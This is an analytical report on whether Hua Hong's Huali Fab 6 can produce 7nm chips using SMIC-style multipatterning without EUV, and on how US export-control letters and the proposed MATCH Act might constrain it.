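Fab 6 must be able to make 7nm chips in some quantity before Hua Hong can relieve a shortage at SMIC, stand in for SMIC in an emergency or give Chinese tools a long trial. There are good reasons to doubt it will do so soon. In March 2026 the company's website still listed the factory's products as 28nm and 22nm chips, at least two generations behind 7nm. Reuters could not determine the yield of the new process, and the initial planned capacity is small. heise online expected the line to be suited mainly to small-scale production at the end of 2026.

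These doubts carry less weight if Huali is getting a finished process from SMIC instead of developing its own. In the SemiAnalysis article *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) write that SMIC is licensing two of its 7nm-class processes, N+2 and N+3, to Hua Hong "at the government's direction rather than by choice". This goes well beyond heise online's guess that Hua Hong was adopting SMIC's process. But it is one sentence in a long article about something else, Ahmad and Wagner don't explain how they know, and no other outlet seems to have reported it.

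### From flat transistors to fins

A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on one part, the gate, controls whether current flows through another, the channel. Foundry processes at 28nm and 22nm generally use flat transistors, where the gate lies on top of the channel. As the channel gets shorter, more current leaks through the silicon underneath, where the gate has little control over it.

At 16nm and 14nm, foundries began standing the channel on its edge, making it a thin wall of silicon called a fin. The gate wraps around three sides of the fin, which gives it much better control over the channel. A taller fin also carries more current without taking up more chip area.

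Good fins are tall, narrow and almost vertical, which makes them fragile. Ahmad and Wagner cut open a recent Huawei phone processor and found that the fins SMIC makes on N+3 are about 9.5 times as tall as they are wide, compared with 7.8 times for TSMC's N6, an improved 7nm process. If fins taper or vary in width, transistors switch at slightly different voltages, and a chip with billions of transistors can tolerate only limited variation. N+3 also uses just two fins per transistor to save space, so one bad fin removes about half of a transistor's current.

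Fab 6's commercial products gave Huali no practice at any of this. SMIC had the advantage of making 14nm chips first.

### Printing 7nm patterns without EUV

The finest pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure depends on the wavelength of its light and on its lens:

half-pitch = k · λ / NA

The pitch is the distance from one line to the next in a repeating pattern, and the half-pitch is half of that. λ is the wavelength, which is 193nm for immersion lithography. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can use. It is 1.35 for an immersion machine, and the water between the lens and the wafer is what allows it to exceed 1. The factor k covers everything else, such as the light-sensitive coating and the angle of the illumination. It can't go below 0.25 for a single exposure, and about 0.28 is realistic in production. That gives

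0.28 × 193nm / 1.35 ≈ 40nm

or a pitch of about 80nm. Even at the theoretical limit of k = 0.25 the pitch would be 71nm.

A typical 28nm process has its finest wires about 90nm apart, so an immersion machine can print them in one go. At 7nm the published dimensions are far smaller, with fins a little over 30nm apart and the finest wires about 40nm apart. Ahmad and Wagner's measurements show how SMIC gets there:

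| Pattern | Pitch on SMIC N+3 | Pitch on TSMC N6 | Likely method on N+3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fins | 30–32nm | 34nm | Quadrupling |
| Lowest wires (M0) | 32.5nm | About 40nm | Quadrupling |
| Second layer of wires (M1) | 38nm | 57nm | Doubling |
| Third layer (M2) | 40nm | About 40nm | Doubling |
| Fourth layer (M3) | 44nm | 40nm | Doubling |
| Fifth to seventh layers (M4–M6) | 80–82nm | Not given | Single exposure |

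The numbers fit the formula closely. Doubling an 80nm pattern gives 40nm, and doubling the theoretical limit gives about 36nm, so a foundry that controls the exposure very well can reach 38nm by doubling, but not 32nm. SMIC has also kept the fifth to seventh wiring layers at the limit of what a single exposure can print, presumably to avoid the cost of doubling them.

An EUV machine has an NA of only 0.33, but its light has a wavelength of 13.5nm. With an undemanding k of 0.4, the same formula gives a half-pitch of 16nm. One EUV exposure can therefore print roughly the same features that SMIC needs a full quadrupling sequence to make.

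### One quadrupling sequence

Ahmad and Wagner worked out how SMIC probably makes the fins on N+3. The process starts from a 128nm pattern and goes roughly like this:

1. The machine prints lines 128nm apart, which is well within its limit. An etching tool cuts this pattern into a temporary layer, leaving a row of ridges.
2. A deposition tool covers everything with a thin, even film. Etching straight down then removes the film from all the flat surfaces, so that it remains only on the two sides of each ridge.
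3. Another etch removes the ridges. The strips of film stay behind, and since each ridge had two sides, they are 64nm apart.
4. Engineers transfer these strips into a lower layer to make a second set of ridges, and repeat the coating and etching. The new strips are 32nm apart.
5. The factory etches the pattern into the silicon to form fins. Further masks then remove the fins that the circuit doesn't need.

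Only the first step uses the lithography machine to create lines. After that, the thickness of the films sets the spacing, and a small error in a film affects the whole wafer. For illustration, suppose in round figures that the ridges are 38nm wide, the first film is 26nm thick and the second is 6nm thick. The fins are then evenly spaced, 32nm apart. If the first film is 1nm too thick, the spacings become 33, 32, 33 and 30nm, in a repeating pattern. The wires in the lowest layer on N+3 are similarly uneven, with widths that alternate between 21.5 and 24nm.

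The masks in the last step pose a different problem, because each has to line up with a pattern already on the wafer. According to heise online, the best machines that ASML may sell to China align to within 1.5nm, while its newest are accurate to less than 1nm. An error of 1.5nm is tolerable on its own, but several masks contribute to a finished structure. If four of them are each off by 1.5nm in unrelated directions, the typical combined error is about 3nm, which is large for fins only 5 or 6nm wide.

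Extra steps also add defects, even if each step is reliable. If a process needs 50 more steps than one using EUV, and each extra step ruins 0.5% of the dies, together they ruin 22% of the dies that would otherwise have worked. The wafer also spends longer in the factory, and the foundry has to buy more etching and deposition tools for the same output.

7nm chips can still be made without EUV. TSMC's first 7nm process didn't use it, and SMIC has since gone further with N+3, which fits 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 107.7 million for TSMC's N6. N6 uses EUV for several layers, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A*. Ahmad and Wagner conclude that SMIC has matched N6 on density but not on cost or maturity.

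### How long SMIC took

SMIC is the only Chinese foundry to have made this jump, so its history is the best guide to how long Huali might need.

| Date | Step | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2019 | SMIC starts volume production at 14nm | |
| October 2020 | A customer tapes out a chip on N+1, SMIC's first 7nm-class process | About a year |
| Mid-2022 | Analysts find an N+1 chip in a Bitcoin-mining machine | About 21 months |
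| August 2023 | Huawei launches the Mate 60 Pro, with a processor made on N+2 | About 13 months |
| November 2025 | Huawei launches phones with the Kirin 9030, made on N+3 | About 27 months |

People disagreed from the start about whether SMIC's N+1 process counted as 7nm. Gu (2020) wrote in *SMIC Graduating from 14nm to Something Sort of Akin to 7nm* in March of that year that reports of a 7nm process were wrong, and that the confusion came from SMIC's favourable comparisons of N+1 with its rivals' 7nm. Gu thought going straight from 14nm to 7nm would have been an extraordinary leap. Seven months later, the Chinese chip designer Innosilicon had taped out a chip on N+1, according to Wccftech's *Chinese SMIC Finishes Tape Out Of Its First Stage 7nm Equivalent Node*, and there was already talk of mass production.

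TechInsights' *SMIC’s Next Generation Process* describes the first N+1 product that anyone outside China examined, a Bitcoin mining chip called the MinerVa. It is a much less demanding chip than a phone or AI processor. Mining chips are small and repeat one simple circuit many times, so a foundry can sell them while its yield is still poor. The MinerVa may have been on sale for some time before TechInsights obtained one, so the step from tape-out to product took at most 21 months.

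The Mate 60 Pro was a bigger achievement, because Huawei needed millions of complex processors for it. TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm N+2 in Huawei Mate 60 Pro* identified the phone's Kirin 9000s as a second-generation 7nm chip. SMIC took nearly four years to get from its first 14nm production to this chip.

Ahmad and Wagner's measurements allow a rough comparison of N+2 with N+3. The standard building blocks of a circuit are 252nm tall on N+2 and 228nm tall on N+3, and the gates are 63nm apart on N+2 and 57nm apart on N+3. If everything else were equal, N+2 would fit about 93 million transistors into a square millimetre, 18% fewer than N+3. N+3 is a substantial improvement, but TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* found it still well short of the 5nm processes at TSMC and Samsung.

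Little doubt remains that SMIC makes these chips in volume. In October 2026 Huawei said it had shipped more than 100 million products with Kirin processors since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*. If every product contained one 7nm-class chip, and SMIC got about 320 working chips from each wafer, it would have needed about 310,000 wafers, or an average of about 8,000 per month. Some of the products may have used older chips, so the figure could be lower.

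Huali's reported schedule is much faster than SMIC's. Research at Fab 6 began in 2025, and the plan was to have capacity for a few thousand wafers per month by the end of 2026. Huali would therefore move from planar transistors to 7nm in less than two years, without a commercial 14nm process in between.

GlobalFoundries is a closer comparison if Huali has a licence. It was making 28nm chips with flat transistors when it licensed Samsung's 14nm process in April 2014, and AMD launched graphics cards with chips made on that process 26 months later, in June 2016. The same interval would put Hua Hong's first important 7nm product between early 2027 and early 2028, depending on when in 2025 the work began. This may be optimistic, because GlobalFoundries had a cooperative licensor, could buy any equipment it wanted and didn't have to learn quadrupling for the whole chip at once. But Huali can learn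 from a foundry that has already made 7nm chips without EUV.

### SMIC's yields

A process that works may still yield too few good chips to be profitable, and estimates of SMIC's yield on AI chips are all second-hand. The lowest estimate comes from a South Korean press report on the Ascend 910B. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* explains that translators disagree about what the report said. It may have meant that four out of five chips were useless, or only that four out of five had some defect. Huawei could still sell many of the merely defective chips by switching off a few faulty cores. Tom's Hardware doubted the first reading, arguing that nobody could afford to make chips at a yield of 20%.

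Most of the later yield estimates are between 30% and 40%. DIGITIMES Asia relayed a Financial Times report from February 2025 that put the 910C's yield at nearly 40% and said Huawei's Ascend production had become profitable for the first time. Three months later, an analyst at Mizuho Securities put it at about 30%, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). Morgan Stanley also forecast a 30% yield for the end of 2025, at 7,000 wafers per month, though Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* took this from an extract posted on social media.

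The estimates may not contradict one another, because nobody defines a working chip. An analyst who counts only perfect dies will get a lower figure than one who counts every die that Huawei can sell. It also isn't always clear whether a 910C yield refers to each of its dies or to the finished two-die package. And some of the 910Cs that Huawei shipped in 2025 contained dies from TSMC, so Huawei's profits are weak evidence of SMIC's yields.

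The same process can have a poor yield on AI chips and a good one on phone chips. If defects fall at random, a process that yields 30% on a die the size of the 910C's would yield about 78% on a 137 mm² phone processor. The most pessimistic expert opinion on Chinese AI chips is based on this difference. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) accepts that N+3 is good enough for a phone, but argues that low yields on much larger dies rule it out for data centres, and that China might continue anyway out of national pride.

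That conclusion seems too strong. When TechInsights published it in March 2026, Huawei was already mass-producing the Ascend 950PR on N+3, using smaller dies that Epoch AI thinks it chose to improve yield. Buyers with few alternatives have also been willing to pay high prices, so a yield that would bankrupt a company competing with Nvidia in the United States can be good enough in China. Heise online similarly suggests that Hua Hong might concentrate on AI accelerators because cost matters less for them than for phone processors.

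SMIC's experience suggests that a new Chinese 7nm line can eventually produce large AI dies at a yield of 30% to 40%, but not that it can start at that yield. SMIC had been making 7nm-class chips for at least two and a half years before anyone reported a 40% yield on Ascend chips.

### What Huali starts with

Huali has been trying to get beyond 22nm for longer than the 2026 reports suggest. In January 2020, Hua Hong Group said that Huali had completed a full run of a 14nm process with fin-shaped transistors, and that more than 25% of its test memory chips worked. Foundries test new processes on memory because it is dense and regular, and engineers can locate each failure precisely. A 25% yield on test memory is an early result and still far from a product.

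No commercial 14nm process seems to have followed. Six years later, Hua Hong's website still listed 22nm as Fab 6's most advanced technology. Huali may have lacked customers, since SMIC was already selling 14nm, or US export controls may have hindered it, or the process may never have worked well enough. Huali's engineers still had some experience with fins and pattern doubling before the 7nm work began. A typical 14nm process requires doubling because its fins are about 48nm apart and its wires about 64nm apart, both too fine for a single exposure, but as far as the public record shows, the engineers had not used quadrupling before.

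Lithography machines probably don't limit the first stage. Fab 6 needs immersion machines for its 28nm chips, and Huali installed an ASML NXT:1980Di there in 2018, a model from the family that SemiAnalysis considers fully capable of 7nm. If each 7nm wafer went through an immersion machine 50 times, 3,000 wafers a month would require 150,000 exposures. One machine averaging 150 wafers an hour around the clock could do about 108,000 a month. Two machines would therefore be enough, and Huali could take them from its 28nm production if it had to. Expanding to tens of thousands of wafers a month would require many more machines, so lithography could then become a limit.

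Little is publicly known about who is doing the work. Bai Peng, the chairman of Hua Hong Semiconductor, spent most of his career at Intel, which introduced fins before any foundry did, but his company doesn't control Fab 6. Huawei's engineers would bring a customer's knowledge of advanced processes. According to Ahmad and Wagner, Huawei was the only customer for TSMC's first process with EUV and one of the first two on its 5nm process. A customer learns a lot about what a good process can do and how to design for it, but it doesn't normally learn the recipes, meaning the gases, temperatures and timings for each of several hundred steps.

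A licence from SMIC would supply those recipes, so the claim by Ahmad and Wagner is important, and there is some reason to believe it. The schedule that Reuters reported is hard to explain without outside help on that scale. The claim also fits what Nikkei Asia's sources said about officials pressing Hua Hong to make advanced chips. CSIS reports that in March 2023 the government put Huawei, SMIC and the toolmakers AMEC and Naura at the centre of a new self-reliance initiative, with Huawei effectively in charge. Officials who could do that could presumably tell SMIC to share a process.

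However, if SMIC is licensing its best technology under orders, it has little reason to help more than it must. It could hand over the documents without sending its most experienced engineers. Huali would also have to adjust any process steps for which its tools differ from SMIC's.

N+2 is easier to make than N+3. Its lowest wires are about 40nm apart and need only double patterning, while those on N+3 need quadruple patterning. As a beginner, Huali would sensibly start with N+2, but only N+3 would spare Huawei a redesign of the Ascend 950.

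### Biren's prototype

Biren is the only company reported to have put a design on Huali's 7nm line. Reuters attributed this to one of its sources in March 2026. Biren didn't respond to Reuters, and nobody has said publicly since then whether the prototype worked.

Biren would gain a lot from a new foundry, even if the early chips were expensive. It had designed its first processor for TSMC's 7nm process, so when it lost access to TSMC, it still had 7nm designs and engineers who knew how to make more of them. SMIC had little 7nm capacity to spare for a small customer.

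If the source is right, the tape-out shows that Huali had got quite far by March. Biren couldn't have finished a layout without a process design kit, so Huali must have settled most of the rules for the process and measured its transistors well enough to model them. Biren must also have thought the process was stable enough to be worth the cost of the masks. (That cost needn't have been millions of dollars. Foundries often let several customers share one set of masks for test chips, and Reuters doesn't say whether Biren's was a full product or a small test design.)

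A prototype run shows very little about yield, though. Suppose Huali made 12 wafers with 80 large dies on each. At a yield of 5%, Biren would get 48 working chips, enough to test and to show to customers. In production, each working die would cost eight times as much at that yield as at 40%. Engineers can also check each of a dozen wafers by hand and repeat steps that go wrong. They can't do this with thousands of wafers a month, and at that volume machines drift, parts wear out and one undetected fault can spoil several weeks of production.

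The prototype may also fail. Large chips often need at least one revision, and on a new process it can be hard to tell whether the design or the factory caused a fault. If Biren takes as long as SMIC's first N+1 customers may have taken, its chips would reach the market by the end of 2027. But Biren may take longer, because an AI processor is much harder to make than a Bitcoin miner.

### The line at the end of 2026

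Reuters' sources said Huali planned to have its first 7nm capacity in place by the end of 2026. As of early December, nobody seems to have reported that it is in place. There is also no published yield, announced product from the line or teardown of a chip made on it.

The few relevant reports from the second half of the year suggest that Hua Hong's 7nm line isn't yet in commercial production. On 20 August, James still described SMIC as China's only 7nm-class foundry. But James made the remark in passing, in an article about SMIC's prices, and may not have checked what Hua Hong was doing. The remark also came more than four months before the deadline.

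Hua Hong Semiconductor's announcements don't show whether the group can make 7nm chips in volume, because the 7nm line would belong to a different company in the group. *Hua Hong Grace eyes silicon photonics expansion* (Li, 2026) reports that the company's news alongside its record third-quarter revenue was about power-management chips and silicon photonics, which uses light to carry data between chips. On 4 December the company told investors that it was still moving equipment into the third phase of its Wuxi site and adjusting the production lines there, with production due in 2027, 第一财经 reported. That is a separate factory for older kinds of chip.

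Hua Hong's silence is only weak evidence of a delay. The group has never publicly acknowledged the project, and it has good reason to keep quiet, since US officials ordered a halt to some equipment shipments to Fab 6 within weeks of the first report about the project. SMIC didn't announce its first 7nm chips either.

Chips would reach customers months after production began, because a 7nm wafer takes around three months to go through a factory, and packaging and testing add more time. If Huali started its first commercial wafers in December 2026, customers would get chips in the spring of 2027 at the earliest. An outside laboratory would then have to obtain one to analyse. Anybody can buy a Huawei phone, but AI processors go straight into data centres. Even for a phone chip, the Kirin 9030, Ahmad and Wagner published their analysis about half a year after the phone went on sale.

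Huali could meet its capacity target by installing enough machines for 3,000 wafers per month, even if it processed only a few hundred while its engineers worked on the yield. That would be normal for a new process, and it is the most likely state of the line at the end of 2026, given that a design was reportedly at the prototype stage in March and that SMIC and GlobalFoundries both took longer than Huali has had. Production large enough to matter to Huawei looks more plausible in late 2027 or 2028, and only if Huali can get the equipment to expand.

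Even a teardown might not show whether Huali or SMIC made a chip. Laboratories identify a process by measuring the fins, gates and wires, and if Huali is running a licensed copy of SMIC's N+2 or N+3, those dimensions should be the same. An analyst might have to rely on small differences in the materials or the shape of the etched features.

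## Whether US export controls can stop the production line

Hua Hong's 7nm line almost certainly needs foreign machines, so the governments that control their export may be able to delay the line or keep it small. About six weeks after Reuters' first report, the US Commerce Department sent letters restricting supplies to the line, but they bound only the companies that received them. The machines China would find hardest to replace come from the Netherlands. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that was not yet law on 8 December 2026, would press the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt American restrictions.

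### The letters of April 2026

Two people told Freifeld that the department had written to at least a handful of suppliers in the week before her story of 28 April. They believed Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA, the largest American makers of chipmaking tools, were among the suppliers. The department ordered the companies to halt certain shipments of tools and other materials to Fab 6 in Shanghai, the reported site of the 7nm work, and to Fab 8a, which Huali does not list on its website and which sources thought was still under construction. The department declined to comment.

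Later accounts make the order sound broader. *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026), a brief by Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, describes a ban on selling equipment to several Hua Hong facilities. The brief cites Reuters for the letters, but Reuters reported only that "certain" shipments to two factories had to stop.

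The department used is-informed letters, in which officials tell a particular company that it now needs a licence to send certain items to a certain customer or factory. Officials don't have to publish a draft rule or wait for comments, and the requirement applies as soon as the company receives the letter. The company can apply for a licence but has to stop the shipments in the meantime. A competitor that gets no letter can keep shipping under the ordinary rules.

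Those rules already restricted American sales to Chinese factories that make advanced chips, but they depend partly on what the exporter knows about the factory. Freifeld points out that it can be hard to tell which factories those are. Once it has received a letter, a toolmaker can't plausibly argue that it thought it was supplying only Fab 6's 28nm production.

In 2022 the department sent similar letters to Nvidia and AMD about AI chips, and to Lam, Applied Materials and KLA about advanced factories in China. It later turned the restrictions into rules that applied to more companies. Freifeld reports that officials under President Trump have used the letters fairly often but have not always followed them with regulations.

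There is little sign of a general rule following this time. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, dates the last substantive update of the controls on chipmaking equipment to December 2024. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a large chip rule in November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, but its summary is about AI chips and overseas data centres, not chipmaking tools. The department doesn't normally publish is-informed letters, so it could have widened or eased the April restrictions without outsiders knowing.

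### What the letters could cost the toolmakers

One of Freifeld's sources said suppliers could lose billions of dollars in sales, especially if they were equipping a new factory or one switching to more advanced chips. The first stage of the 7nm line can't account for that much. If 7nm equipment costs around $200 million per 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity, a line for 3,000 wafers a month needs about $600 million of tools from all its suppliers combined. Losses in the billions would imply that Hua Hong was planning something much larger, perhaps at Fab 8a, or that the source was including several years of later orders.

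Lam earned about 35% of its recent quarterly revenue in China, and Applied Materials about 30%, according to figures cited in TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Moves to Block Chip Tool Shipments to China No.2 Foundry* (2026). On the day of Freifeld's story, Applied Materials' shares closed down 5.8%, KLA's 4.7% and Lam's 3.1%, but the letters probably explain little of the decline. investingLive, a financial news site, reported that the shares had already fallen 5% to 6% that day because of a report about OpenAI.

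### New tools, spare parts and service

Lam and Applied Materials make etching and deposition tools, while KLA makes equipment that measures wafers and finds defects. A factory without EUV lithography needs many of all three kinds of tool. The quadrupling sequence that SMIC probably uses for its fins needs only one lithography exposure to create the lines, but two film depositions and about seven etches. Engineers also have to measure each film closely.

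| Type of tool | American suppliers | Suppliers elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Etching | Lam, Applied Materials | Tokyo Electron (Japan); AMEC and Naura (China) |
| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam | Tokyo Electron; ASM International (Netherlands); Naura and Piotech (China) |
| Measurement and inspection | KLA, Applied Materials | Hitachi High-Tech (Japan); Skyverse and SiCarrier (China) |
| Immersion lithography | None | ASML (Netherlands); Nikon (Japan); Yuliangsheng (China), still on test |

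KLA's equipment may be the hardest of the American tools to replace. investingLive expects KLA's dominance of process control to protect its sales, but that dominance also leaves Hua Hong with fewer alternatives, especially because Chinese companies are weak in this type of equipment.

Blocking new tools limits how far a factory can grow, but the machines already installed keep running. Withholding spare parts and service gradually makes those machines less productive. According to ChinaTalk, ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese factories to calibrate machines, replace parts and prevent breakdowns.

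Freifeld doesn't say whether the April letters cover parts and service as well as new tools. But ChinaTalk reports that American toolmakers are already forbidden to service advanced Chinese factories. If officials now regard Fab 6 as advanced, the American companies probably have to stop servicing their machines there. ASML and Tokyo Electron can continue servicing theirs, because the Dutch and Japanese governments still allow it.

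A small line could tolerate considerable downtime from lost service. At 50 immersion exposures per wafer, two machines could handle 3,000 wafers a month even if each was idle 30% of the time. At 30,000 wafers a month, Hua Hong would need about 14 machines if they never stopped, but 20 if each was idle 30% of the time. It would have to find the extra six in China if it could no longer import them.

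### The case that controls can hold the line back

Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the letters "overdue" and welcomed them as a first step. But he told Freifeld that they would have no effect unless they covered all shipments from American toolmakers, including those from overseas subsidiaries. Lam, Applied Materials and KLA all have factories in Southeast Asia, and could supply Hua Hong from there if the letters covered only exports from the United States. Freifeld doesn't report whether the letters cover shipments from those factories.

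Burnham wants Washington to go further and work with Japan and the Netherlands to close the gaps in those countries' controls. If they refuse, he suggests Washington could threaten to use the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US licence requirements to some goods made abroad with American technology. A rule of this kind cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. Burnham also mentions that neither Hua Hong nor Huali was under US trade sanctions in April, so officials still had stronger measures available. He accepts that Washington can't fully prevent China from building up its foundries, but argues for slowing it down.

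Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee and supports the bill, claimed in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that without these machines and parts "China can't make their own chips". Taken literally, this is wrong, because Chinese toolmakers already supply many of the country's production lines. The claim is more defensible for immersion lithography. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, argues that lithography machines need constant support from the engineers who build them, and that ending that support could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years.

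The time needed to qualify replacements is probably a better argument for the letters than any of these. If Huali lost an American tool in April 2026 and immediately found a Chinese one, the usual 18 to 24 months of testing would end between October 2027 and April 2028. A Tokyo Electron machine that SMIC already used for the same step would take less time, especially if Huali has licensed SMIC's process, but Huali would still have to order the machine, install it and adjust the process. A delay of about a year would matter because Huawei may want the line mainly for the chips it launches in 2027 and 2028.

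### The case that Hua Hong can get round them

Freifeld reports that Hua Hong may be able to replace the American tools with foreign or Chinese ones. The letters can't stop Tokyo Electron, for example, from selling it an etching tool. Hua Hong could also have bought much of what it needed before April, since the 7nm research reportedly began in 2025.

ChinaTalk makes the opposing case more fully, though it concludes that the MATCH Act would have a real effect on China's ability to use banned tools. On servicing, it mainly argues that most of the field engineers who maintain ASML's and Tokyo Electron's machines in China are Chinese, so Chinese chipmakers could hire them at higher salaries if the companies left. Some specialised jobs need staff from the Netherlands or elsewhere, but ChinaTalk doesn't expect factories to stop for lack of engineers.

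Parts are a bigger problem. The lasers in a lithography machine wear out, and they usually come from Cymer, which ASML owns, or from Gigaphoton of Japan. ChinaTalk suggests that a Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might provide substitutes, and reports that unauthorised sellers of parts are common in the industry. It also describes Chinese etching and deposition tools as at or near the level that advanced chips require, but not Chinese lithography tools. If ASML's machines in China stopped working, advanced chipmaking there could halt for some years, according to ChinaTalk.

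China has many of these machines. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), relaying the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad, reports that Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion worth of deep-ultraviolet machines between 2024 and early 2026, and that more than 300 are thought to be running. If 30 of them were immersion machines devoted to 7nm, they could expose about 65,000 wafers a month. Most of the 300 are presumably used for older chips, and some may not be immersion machines. But if Beijing ordered a few moved to Hua Hong from other factories, that might help the company more than a ban on new machines would hurt it.

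Critics quoted in the Dutch report also warn that Chinese companies could take the machines apart and copy them if ASML stopped maintaining them. Copying them would be hard, because the optics and the accuracy of the moving stages come from decades of manufacturing experience. The broader claim that bans speed up the switch to domestic tools has better support. Bernstein's analysts traced Chinese factories' new willingness to test domestic tools to the controls of October 2022. However, Beijing's reported quota for domestic equipment was in place before the Hua Hong letters, so much of the switch would happen even without the letters.

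The best evidence is SMIC's record. American companies have been barred from servicing advanced Chinese factories since 2022, yet SMIC has introduced its N+2 and N+3 processes since then. Equipment problems reportedly reduced its yield. This suggests that losing American tools and service makes 7nm production more expensive and less reliable but doesn't stop it. SMIC has not lost Dutch and Japanese service, so its record doesn't show what would happen without them.

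### The Dutch and Chinese responses

ASML's exports of immersion machines to China are only partly restricted. *US bill targets ASML’s immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that the company needs a licence for the more advanced models. In the same week as the Commerce Department's letters, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to press for tighter limits. Moolenaar expected ASML to begin shipping some of its deep-ultraviolet machines to China as soon as that autumn, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026).

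The Dutch government has resisted the MATCH Act. It considers exports from the Netherlands a matter for Dutch policy, and Prime Minister Jetten and the trade minister, Sjoerdsma, promised to do everything in their power to have the act scrapped. Chinese customers account for about a fifth of ASML's sales, and *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) cites a JPMorgan estimate that the proposed controls would reduce the company's 2028 revenue by 10%.

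China's public response has been general. In June, Commerce Ministry spokesperson He Yongqian accused the United States of abusing export controls and urged it to stop discriminating against China, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026). The spokesperson was answering a question about American efforts to close "regulatory loopholes" for chips and did not mention Hua Hong. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that Beijing objected again in July, when the MATCH Act and two other bills seemed likely to be added to the US defence bill.

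According to IO+, China adopted decrees in 2026 under which it can severely punish a foreign company for breaking a contract in order to obey another country's sanctions. These decrees are less visible than other measures but may matter more. If the MATCH Act became law and ASML had a service contract with a Chinese factory, the company might have to break either Chinese or American rules.

### What the MATCH Act would do

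Lawmakers from both parties introduced the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act) in April 2026. Its main provision would give allied countries a deadline to match American controls on chipmaking equipment. If they missed it, the US government would have to extend its own controls to their companies' products, on the basis that those products contain American technology.

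The first version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would have covered Fab 6 whichever Hua Hong company owns it. It applied to any factory that Huawei or Hua Hong owned or controlled, that shared an owner with either, or that manufactured at their direction. It also applied to SMIC and China's main memory makers. It would have covered Fab 8a before the factory made any chips, as well as Hua Hong's factories for older chips.

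Later that month, the House committee considered a much narrower text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Considers Softening Proposed China Chip Tool Bill* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the original bill had unsettled the industry in the United States and abroad.

| | Original bill | Committee substitute |
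|---|---|---|
| Hua Hong and Huawei | Named | Not named |
| Which factories it covers | All those linked to the named companies, and any others in China making advanced chips | Those making advanced chips, and restricted sites of SMIC and the memory makers |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days, or up to 240 with a waiver | 240 days, or up to 300 with a waiver |
| Service at covered factories | Licence required and refused | Licence required, with no automatic refusal |
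| New immersion machines | Barred throughout China | Barred throughout China, according to TrendForce |

(Both versions make exceptions for existing factories in China that belong to companies from elsewhere.)

Under the substitute, Hua Hong's position would depend on whether officials decided that a factory was "engaged in the production" of advanced chips. A commercial 7nm line would clearly qualify. A line still making prototypes might be arguable, and a factory under construction would not seem to qualify until it started production. Hua Hong would lose access to new immersion machines either way, because that ban would apply to the whole country.

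The substitute would also restrict what foreign companies could sell to Chinese toolmakers' facilities, and would require officials to assess components such as lithography light sources and the power generators used in etching tools. This partly answers the substitution argument, since Chinese machines that contain foreign parts would become harder to build. SiCarrier's domestic parts would then become more valuable, if they are as good as the company has advertised.

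### The bill's progress in Congress

On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee adopted a further amendment and approved the bill by 36 votes to 8, according to the committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). The bill's supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By mid-July the bill was in a package of amendments to the Senate's version, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks' office.

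Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to the plan on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Faisal reports that allies would have 150 days, and that companies such as ASML would need US permission to service restricted tools in China instead of facing an outright ban. Faisal doesn't mention Hua Hong, so the broad wording about its factories may not have returned.

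Five days later the outcome looked less certain. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said the bill was too broad and might slip to 2027 if lawmakers could not amend it in time, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). He still expected enough support for restricting China's access to chip technology in general. Sjoerdsma was due in Washington that week to argue against the bill.

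Even if the bill passed quickly, it would come too late to affect Huali's target for the end of 2026. If it became law on 31 December with a 150-day deadline, the controls on allied companies would not have to begin until the end of May 2027. By then, Chinese chipmakers would have had more than a year since the bill's introduction to stock up on machines and parts. The section of the original text that lets officials extend the deadline mentions the risk of stockpiling.

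### Evidence that would settle the argument

Huali could reach the target of a few thousand wafers a month with tools it bought before the letters, so meeting it would be weak evidence about whether the controls work. Growth to 10,000 or more would be much stronger evidence that they don't. If the line stayed small, the controls could be the cause, but so could low yield or a shortage of memory for Huawei's chips. SMIC is a useful comparison because it has been under restrictions for longer. If SMIC kept expanding its 7nm production while Hua Hong did not, Hua Hong's inexperience would be a more likely cause than export controls.

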